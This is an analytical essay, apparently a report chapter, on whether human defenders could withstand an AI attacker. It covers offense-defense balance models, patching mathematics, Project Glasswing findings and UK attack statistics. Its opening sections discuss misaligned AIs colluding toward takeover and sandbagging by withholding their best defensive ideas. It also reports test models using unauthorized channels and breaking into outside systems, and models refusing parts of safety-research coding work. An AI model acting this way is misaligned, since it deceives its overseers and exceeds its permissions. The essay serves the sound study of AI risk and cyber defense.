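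If the attacker and the defenders' tools come from the same developer, or from developers with similar methods, they may share goals as well as blind spots. This was a central issue in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion that Kokotajlo started in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had argued that defensive technology could prevent the takeover in Kokotajlo's scenario. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that AIs would build all of this technology, and that the best AIs in the scenario are allied, so they could fail to build a defense that would block the takeover, or build it badly. Demski doubted that having more AI companies would solve this, because even thousands of them would use similar methods and data.

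Buterin suggested wearable devices that protect people from infection. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if every superintelligence is misaligned, nobody trustworthy is left to develop them. Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

These arguments are about superintelligence, and they don't all apply equally to an attacker of ordinary strategic skill. Related models could have the same faults because of their shared origin, regardless of how well they plan. Cooperation is harder, because the attacker and the tools would have to find each other, agree on terms and keep the agreement secret from people who can monitor the tools' messages. Copies of one model might have less to negotiate, since they may have the same goals.

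An AI might also do better by siding with people. The commenter GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI could help humanity defeat the others in return for most of the universe's resources. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal with a superintelligence. If the AI planned no better than people do, they could judge its motives about as well as they judge a foreign government's. But they would be unwise to accept software from it as a guarantee.

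There is little evidence so far on whether models would cooperate against their users. In another incident in July 2026, according to OpenAI, several of its models under test communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into outside systems. The unauthorized communication weakens Barak's case for using models to monitor other models, but it doesn't show that models would help an attacker against the people they work for.

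### Defenses that a tool leaves out

An AI tool can weaken its users without doing anything visibly wrong, by withholding its best ideas. The researcher Tom Davidson thought developers could catch this by asking their AI for the 50 most promising ways to improve defense and having human experts separately write their own list. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Developers could then train it not to, which might also remove some of the underlying misalignment.

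Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them. But few people would conclude that the company was evil, because reasonable people disagree about what it should do. Similarly, a misaligned AI could work enthusiastically on many defensive projects, except the ones that would stop it. A few employees might become suspicious, but they couldn't convince enough of their colleagues.

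Finnveden thought the analogy underestimated how much power developers have over their AI. He argued that OpenAI would probably change if the US government and most of civil society pressed it to, and that a company united behind Davidson's test would have similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried more about competitors, China and terrorists. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make this much effort, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

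Human disagreement makes the test less sensitive. In the earlier study of AI safety proposals, one experienced researcher would agree with the others' preferences only about 77 percent of the time, so a project missing from an AI's list could easily reflect an honest difference of opinion. The test is more useful if AI strategy plateaus near the human level, because people can then choose which projects matter about as well as the AI can, and an AI that repeatedly ignores good projects will stand out. The comparison can't reveal a clever technical idea that no human expert would have had. Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, noted in the same discussion that having to hide a discovery for long could significantly constrain an AI only somewhat better than people.

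*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related kind of sabotage. It had four leading models act as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would undermine safety research. It found no confirmed case, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do some of the work. Refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because users can see it and try another tool. However, the models are now more than a year old, and this kind of test is better at catching bad code than at catching an idea the model left out.

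Defenders could reduce their dependence on one developer by comparing tools from several. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning AI to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month delay is acceptable, since an attacker would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Defenders who prefer open models, which they can run on their own computers, are typically already about that far behind in hacking. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Even these open models would be less independent than they look if their developers trained them partly on the output of the leading models, as they might have, given Demski's point about shared data.

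## When equal skill favors attack and when it favors defense

If the defenders' tools are trustworthy and exactly as good as the attacker's, whether the defenders can hold out depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend. In some contests, better tools for both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later, while in others they keep helping the attacker.

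### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article started the modern debate, described the ease of attack by how much a side must spend on attack to overcome a given amount of spending on defense, and by how much it gains from moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for keeping the two separate. They defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1, and defense has the advantage.

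Writers on hacking use "offense-defense balance" more loosely. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several outcomes it can refer to: the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the influence an aggressor gains by threatening them, and the inconvenience of defense, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a small country that can threaten many of a rich country's computers may gain influence while attacking less often. Even spending is hard to measure, because estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn doubts that any single definition would be useful and prefers to ask how AI will shift each part of the balance.

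For people facing an AI attacker, cost and damage both matter. A data theft and an engineered pandemic might be equally cheap to carry out and equally expensive to prevent, but defenders can survive many data thefts.

Lohn also collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it, and these differences remain even when both sides have equal tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders in critical sectors have trouble adopting AI tools because there are no standard quality checks to show that the tools are reliable, a constraint attackers don't face. The report leaves open which side AI will help more.

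### Spending more on both sides

A fixed ratio such as 3 to 1 implies that nothing changes if both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* why this is often wrong. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can walk around it. Twice the money buys a complete wall, which is far more than twice as useful. In 1940, France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to take advantage of the gap.

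Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success might mean territory captured, soldiers who get through, or secrets stolen. An analyst can measure the balance between attack and defense by fixing a level of success and finding the ratio of investments that would achieve it, or by fixing the ratio and finding how well the attacker would do. Fixing the ratio at one to one fits the case of equal tools. If the attacker's expected success rises and then falls as both sides invest more, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

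The paper's first model is a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, up to the number that can usefully fight in one place. In the paper's example, the front has ten points, each point has room for one unit of force, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through.

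If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 units in the fight and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two or three units, the attacker gets 1.2 through. With four units each, it gets only 0.8 through, and with five, none, because the defender then has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any of them. Concentrating its forces helped the attacker against the thousand separate targets in the earlier example, but it stops helping once the defender is strong everywhere.

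The other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them. If there are ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 again when each finds nine. If both find all ten, the attacker has none.

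The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that looking for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker has probably found different ones. In this model, his argument holds while both sides find few flaws but fails once they find most of them. Better AI has the same effect in the model as more effort. An AI tool that makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws might therefore help the attacker now, even if a hundredfold improvement would help the defender.

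Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce OD-scaling:

- A defender that fully covers a point gives the attacker almost nothing there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if the attacker gets through somewhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

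Missile defense probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, and both sides fire equal numbers. On average, one missile gets through if each side fires ten, and 100 get through if each fires 1,000. To stop them all, the defender would have to fire interceptors so densely that they would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

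They leave pathogen attacks and phishing (tricking people into giving access) for later work. The conditions give some idea of what to look for in these cases. Defenders can patch a known software flaw, but they can't make every employee immune to deception. Whether they could ever protect every person from every pathogen depends heavily on physical protection, which takes time to build.

### A program with 100 flaws

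Whether an attacker has any zero-days may matter more than how many it has. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an equally skilled attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

For a single flaw, the chance that only the attacker finds it is *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 flaws is 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^100. This assumes that discoveries are independent and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. In the last column of the table, one repair in a hundred comes too late when both sides find the same flaw.

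| Chance of finding each flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Attacker's chance of success, instant repair | Attacker's chance of success, 1% of repairs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% | 67% |

With instant repair, the attacker's chance of getting in rises and then falls as both sides get better at finding flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. But it stays close to 100 percent for most of the range. A defender that improves from finding half the flaws to finding 90 percent leaves the attacker with far fewer zero-days but almost the same chance of getting in. The attacker is more likely to fail than succeed only when both sides can find at least 99.3 percent of the flaws, or about 99.93 percent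 in a program with 1,000 flaws. Defenders could therefore improve for years without a visible drop in successful attacks.

Late repairs matter most when both sides are very good at finding flaws, because the attacker then finds nearly every flaw and any late repair gives it a way in. Even if both sides find everything, the attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least one of 100 repairs is late. Since the defender already finds every flaw in that case, it can reduce the risk only by repairing them faster.

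Independence is also a strong assumption. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Suppose each side finds half the flaws, and there is a 90 percent chance that any given flaw is found by both sides or by neither. The attacker still succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, because the flaws that only one side finds give it enough chances. If that 90 percent rises to 99 percent, the attacker's chance of success falls to 39 percent. So although related models on both sides are a problem if defenders want to trust their tools, they help the defender in this search. But an attacker that knows which model the defenders use can concentrate on whatever that model tends to miss.

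Garfinkel and Dafoe think attackers and defenders may well find more of the same flaws with highly optimized tools than they would by searching manually. This overlap could offset the attacker's early gain from better tools, so they call the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

Lohn's lists include the arguments that attackers need only one success and that attackers must get through every defense. Both can be true, because a network can have many entrances and several layers of defense behind each one. Suppose the attacker has to break through three separate programs in a row, each with 100 flaws, and the defender instantly repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is about 25 percent, compared with 63 percent against a single program. If each side finds 99.9 percent, the chance is about 0.1 percent, compared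 with 10 percent. If each side finds only half the flaws, the extra layers make almost no difference.

### Finding every flaw and keeping up with new ones

Defenders usually search repeatedly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows how long they would have to keep searching. The paper is about protecting AI systems from attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the mathematics applies equally to flaws in ordinary software.

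Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each round of testing finds each remaining flaw with probability at least *e*. Defenders repair every flaw they find before the next round, and no later update undoes a repair. A given flaw then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *e*)^*t*, so the chance that at least one flaw survives is at most *N*(1 − *e*)^*t*. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that ln(*N*/*d*)/*e* rounds, rounded up, are enough to repair every flaw with probability at least 1 − *d*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

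If a system has 1,000 flaws and each round of searching has a 1 percent chance of finding any given one, defenders need 991 rounds to be 95 percent sure of finding them all. For a million flaws they need only 1,682, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of flaws. How hard the flaws are to find matters much more. If each round has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, defenders need about 30,000 rounds to be 95 percent sure of finding that flaw alone. An attacker that searches differently from the defenders' tools may find it easily.

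A single repair can also remove a whole family of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one attack at random each round. Suppose 1,000 attacks work at the start. If each repair blocks only the attack just tried, the tester needs about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average drops to about 520 rounds. This is one way defenders could gain more from good engineering than attackers do.

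Defenders are no longer guaranteed to finish if new flaws keep appearing. Majumdar and Chavan use the example of AI systems that accept longer and longer inputs, which allows attacks that were previously too long to fit. Defenders will eventually block each attack, but at any moment there may be others they haven't reached. If one new flaw appears per round, and each open flaw has a 1 percent chance of being found and repaired in a round, each flaw stays open for about 100 rounds on average, and in the long run about 100 flaws are open at any time. To have a 95 percent chance that no flaw is open at a given moment, defenders would have to slow the arrival of new flaws to about one every 2,000 rounds.

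Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds a limit on how many flaws an organization can repair at once. If AI speeds up discovery until more flaws arrive than the staff can repair, the backlog grows, and overworked staff get worse at choosing what to repair first. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity reduced the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent reduced it only to 0.83. Doing both brought it to 0.62. (The summary at the start of Faghani's paper favors weaker connections over faster repair in networks with a few central hubs. This simulation used such a network and found the reverse.)

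Speeding up attack and defense equally can also harm defenders, even if the odds of any single flaw being exploited stay the same. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) treat open flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when someone patches or exploits it. Suppose 100 flaws appear each month and attackers exploit ten of them before anyone patches them. If AI makes flaws appear, get patched and get exploited ten times faster, attackers still exploit one flaw in ten, but that is now 100 a month. Yun and colleagues show that successful attacks can rise more than proportionally. They also found, in data on open-source software, that some repairs take far longer than usual, which keeps the queue long.

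Better management could offset some of this. When Yun and colleagues replayed the open-source data, a policy that adjusted repair effort as conditions changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90 percent on the same budget. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports that balancing a fixed budget between finding and patching flaws minimizes the expected number of successful attacks. Defenders who spend their whole budget on AI that finds flaws would miss this gain.

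### When faster repair discourages an attack

Majumdar and Chavan also study the incentive to attack. In their game, the defender first chooses how much to invest in finding flaws and in recovering from break-ins. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. It gains more the longer it stays inside the system, and it has to commit resources to its search in advance.

The attacker gives up if the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the defender's recovery rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of access and the attacker's search speed, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. In the baseline example, both of the defender's rates are 1, so their product is below the threshold of 4. The attacker therefore searches, and it breaks in half of the time.

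Suppose AI makes both sides search ten times faster. The defender's product rises to 10 and the threshold to 40, so the attacker still succeeds half the time. If AI also makes recovery ten times faster, the product rises to 100, and searching is no longer worthwhile for the attacker. Equal improvement in finding flaws therefore doesn't change the outcome here, and the defender wins only because AI also speeds up recovery.

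The result depends on the attacker needing time inside the system. A criminal who wants to watch a bank's payments for a month loses most of the benefit if the bank recovers in an hour, but an AI that needs ten minutes to copy itself to another data center loses nothing. If the attacker values one success enormously, the threshold may also be too high for any defender to meet at a reasonable cost.

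### Near a performance ceiling

So far both sides have had equally good tools, but defenders may begin with better ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how that lead could protect people and how it could disappear. As chips and training methods improve, reaching a given level of AI performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Small developers can therefore eventually build what only the largest could before.

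The same improvements help the largest developers build even better models, which they can use to detect attacks and to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. As long as performance keeps improving and the largest developers keep investing, defenders' models can stay ahead of an attacker's older or smaller model.

This changes if a task has a performance ceiling, a level beyond which better models add little. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leading developers have almost no room to improve, and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues argue that the offense-defense balance may then decide the outcome, because defenders can no longer count on having better models.

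In the example of the program with 100 flaws, suppose the defender finds 99.9 percent of them and the attacker only 1 percent. The attacker succeeds about one time in a thousand. If the attacker catches up while the defender still finds 99.9 percent, the attacker's chance rises to 10 percent, because most of the defender's protection came from its lead.

The effect of a ceiling on tool performance depends on its height and on whether both sides miss the same flaws. If both sides' tools stop improving once they find 90 percent of flaws, and each side misses different ones, the attacker will keep succeeding nearly every time. If no tool can find the last 10 percent, the attacker can't use those flaws either.

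A plateau in strategic skill limits defenders as well as attackers. A country with the best AI can't expect to outplan an attacker with a merely good one, so defenders have to find their advantage in technical quality, numbers or preparation.

Pilz and colleagues think more computing power can help even near a performance ceiling, because a developer can use it to run more copies of its model or run them faster. That works well for checking a billion lines of code. It may help less in biology, where they suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

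### Whether the balance has changed before

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that history gives little reason to expect AI to change the balance between attack and defense. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world and no major country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite gunpowder, aircraft and tanks.

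Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it captures, and hackers need to keep their own computers secure. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps each side attack but also makes each side more vulnerable.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better measure, and it suggests that the balance has changed a lot. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely controlled far less than 1 percent. The graph of war deaths also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes very large swings look small.

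The evidence from hacking has a similar weakness. Businesses put valuable things online only if they think they can protect them, so modest losses could reflect caution rather than a stable balance between attack and defense. In encryption, the balance has shifted a great deal toward defenders. Allied codebreakers read many of Germany's secret messages during the Second World War, but anyone can now download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break directly. Online shopping and banking depend on that change.

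O'Keefe's more important objection is that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Fort builders eventually learned to resist cannon, but too late to help people whose castle walls had already fallen. Tabarrok's record covers centuries in which defenders usually had years to adapt. If an AI attacker works much faster than people, it could exploit a gap before they close it, even if the long-run trend is flat. Its technical work would reveal the gap, so it wouldn't need superhuman strategy to recognize it.

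O'Keefe also doubts that an AI would have to defend itself against every weapon it used. For example, it could poison the air without harming its own hardware. But as with an engineered plague, it would first have to stop depending on people for electricity and repairs.

Tabarrok's explanation is more convincing for hacking. The attacker runs on software and hardware that have flaws, and defenders can search for those flaws with the same tools. If defenders can find the computers it runs on, a technology that favors offense could help them remove it. But an attacker that spreads across thousands of stolen machines can keep operating after losing most of them, while losing its only patient database would seriously harm a hospital.

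Finally, O'Keefe points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. No known conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but such conflicts have happened several times a century since. A commenter answered that older wars were just as destructive for the people in them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population, but it barely affected the world total because the fighting was local. On this reading, the weapons matter less than how much of the world is at war at once. Software and air travel connect places that an older war would not have reached, so an AI attacker could do damage in many countries at once without better weapons than the defenders in any of them.

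## Hacking and software security

A software flaw becomes dangerous when an attacker finds it and stays dangerous until the organizations that run the software install a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the checking, fixing and installing.

### From discovery to installation

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how a flaw usually gets fixed. A researcher finds it and privately tells the vendor (the company or volunteer group that makes the software). The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch to repair it, and checks that the patch doesn't break anything else. It then releases the patch with a public notice listing the affected versions. Finally, every organization that runs the software has to work out whether it is affected, test the patch on its own systems, and install it.

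| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searching code, for both sides | Very little |
| Confirming it | Reproducing the fault | Human reviewers |
| Repairing it | Writing and testing a patch | Maintainers' attention |
| Installing the patch | Listing affected machines, testing for side effects | Permission to interrupt services, old equipment |
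| Attacking those who haven't installed it | Working out the flaw from the patch, finding exposed systems | Very little |

The public notice normally leaves out how to exploit the flaw, which used to give organizations some time. But a patch shows what the vendor changed, and AI can work backward from the change. One of the two writers used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, starting from public notices and the software's published code history.

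Suppose that each month, half of the organizations that still lack a patch install it. A quarter of the organizations are still exposed if attackers take two months to build an attack, and 98 percent are if attackers take one day. To bring that down to a quarter within a day, half of the remaining organizations would have to install the patch every 12 hours.

Many organizations are much slower than that. Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to a government survey that Murphy and Stone cite. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The same year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through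 it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate list of its machines, which AI can now do automatically.

Defenders also have reason to install patches slowly, because patches sometimes break things. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability as an advantage for attackers, since an attacker can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten and a hospital can't. He thinks AI could help a great deal by testing updates, but defenders may also need better ways to install them without a restart. Otherwise, restarts and approvals would limit how much defenders gain from faster tools.

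### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an early test of AI on defense called the AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025. Teams competed to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws planted in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organizers knew how many flaws had been planted, so they could count the ones a system missed. Nobody can do this for the flaws already in real software, because there is no complete list of them.

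Project Glasswing is a much larger effort on real software. Anthropic began it in April 2026 by giving selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

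Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, and most of those flaws have not reached the end of the process. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
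| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the 217 are the entries whose status in the ledger is "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. So maintainers have patched between 4 and 12 percent of what Anthropic reported. Users who haven't installed a patch are still exposed to the flaw it fixes.

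Neither count includes fixes that partners made to their own software, which seem to go much faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers using a related tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company can tell its engineers to fix its own code, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

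Some of the unpatched reports don't describe real problems. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). False alarms take up the time of maintainers, who already limit the pace of patching. KIberblick runs its own AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported only 120 flaws, but maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them.

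VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, sees the same figures as a failure. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. The ledger also has 1,654 entries marked as duplicates, about 23 percent of those listed. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. This overlap helps defenders if the other finder also reports the flaw, but if that finder is an attacker, defenders have gained nothing from knowing about a flaw they hadn't fixed.

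Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. That conclusion may be premature, because the flaws were found early so that they could be repaired before anyone attacked, and nobody can count attacks that victims haven't noticed. Still, the low number is a good reason not to assume that every flaw would let attackers into a hospital's systems. Mythos Preview can also carry out attacks. Anthropic reports that it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish.

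### Which advantages survive against an AI attacker

Lohn drew his lists of nine advantages for attackers and nine for defenders from writing about human hackers, and some of the defenders' advantages depend on the attacker being human. Criminals fear arrest and governments fear retaliation, but an AI attacker that expects people to shut it down anyway has less reason to fear either. Defenders also outnumber human attackers by a wide margin, but an AI attacker can run as many copies of itself as its computing power allows.

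Outnumbering attackers still helps defenders because they can share information. If one bank detects a new technique, its security supplier can automatically warn thousands of other customers, so the technique may stop working everywhere. An attacker that tries many targets at once therefore gives defenders more chances to learn its methods and trace it.

Defenders should also keep the advantage of controlling their own network. A defender can run the largest available model on its own machines and give it every log and every line of code. An intruder has to use the victim's computers without being noticed or send data to a model elsewhere, which may also set off an alarm. This could handicap an attacker that is a very large model. Controlling the network doesn't help against searches the attacker can run on its own computers, such as looking for flaws in open-source code.

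Defenders can also slow an intruder down. Many systems already lock an account after several wrong passwords. An organization could similarly require a person to approve large file transfers or the deletion of important data. Everyone's work would take a little longer, but even an attacker that thinks 50 times faster than people would have to wait for approval.

The attacker's best-known advantage is that it needs only one success. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million ways into a system, and a weak attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If any of the attacker's thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker gets in. If there are 1,001,000 ways in altogether, the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of them, but an attacker that finds its thousand at random still has a 63 percent chance of finding an open one. Its chance is zero if it finds only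 ways in that the defender also finds.

Layers of defense, such as a firewall followed by antivirus software, reduce the attacker's chances, and a failed attempt at any layer may reveal the attacker's methods. In the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, by contrast, one mistake in a widely used security library exposed private data directly, with few other defenses to protect it. Users of many products then had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild its software, and they never got a repair if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

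### Organizations that already fall behind

Murphy and Stone argue that debates about whether AI favors attack or defense mostly describe companies like Google, which can turn new research into protection within months. The rest, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In the British survey, only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had trained staff in security during the past year.

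Many organizations have escaped attack because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 worth of labor and has a 2 percent chance of earning a $100,000 ransom. The expected income is only $2,000, so a criminal motivated by money would not attack. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the victim's defenses haven't changed. AI also lets less skilled people attack, and it removes some of the clues, such as working hours and reused code, that investigators use to identify attackers.

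An AI attacker might attack these organizations for reasons other than ransom. It could use their computers to run copies of itself or to hide where an attack comes from, and their staff and suppliers may have access to better-defended companies. So a plan to hold off an AI attacker can't rely only on the strongest companies.

Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations. If expert AI becomes widely available, any of them could configure its systems as well as a large company does. Some might even be harder to attack than large companies, because they have fewer systems. Murphy and Stone agree that AI will make code cheaper to review and networks easier to monitor. But networks vary more between companies than code does, so each company has to pay to fit new tools to its own equipment. Some of that equipment, such as a water pump, may run on decades-old software that engineers are afraid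 to change.

Waiting until after an attack to invest could also fail. Companies tend to increase security spending sharply after an attack, but if thousands do so in the same month, there won't be enough security staff to hire. Improvements can also take years, and Equifax had still not finished the ones it needed two years after starting. Companies also don't pay for all the harm they cause. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of gasoline across the American South, but the company had little reason to spend money on protecting drivers from shortages. Rules on patching, or public money for it, would therefore protect more people than letting each company decide how much to spend on security.

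### Attacks by people using AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers had broken into systems and disrupted services using software built for testing an organization's defenses. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that they combined this software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

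UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers mostly exploited problems such as weak passwords, rather than new flaws or known flaws that organizations had failed to patch. Organizations had left these problems alone for years, and AI tools could find them within minutes. According to CyberScoop, the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

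The agency's annual review, which covers the year to August 2026, is consistent with this. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on applications open to the internet, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks and considered 80 of them nationally significant. It also expects attackers to improve. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

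Defenders are also using AI. In a pilot project, the NCSC used leading models to search government code and found hundreds of possible problems. But the agency sees a widening gap between organizations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Attackers also have plenty of flaws to choose from. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published between January and early November 2026. Murphy and Stone argue that human attackers lack the capacity to exploit every flaw, so defenders need to repair only some urgently, if they can tell which. AI could let attackers exploit many more.

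The British figures describe attackers who mostly want money or secrets and stop looking once they find an easy way in. They show that old weaknesses are enough for most attackers, but not what a better attacker could do against an organization that had fixed them. Google has confirmed one case in which attackers used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Such attacks could be routine for an AI attacker with superhuman technical skill. Basic precautions would then stop a much smaller share of attacks, though they would still force the attacker to use previously unknown flaws, which defenders might notice and repair.

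### What a mathematical proof guarantees

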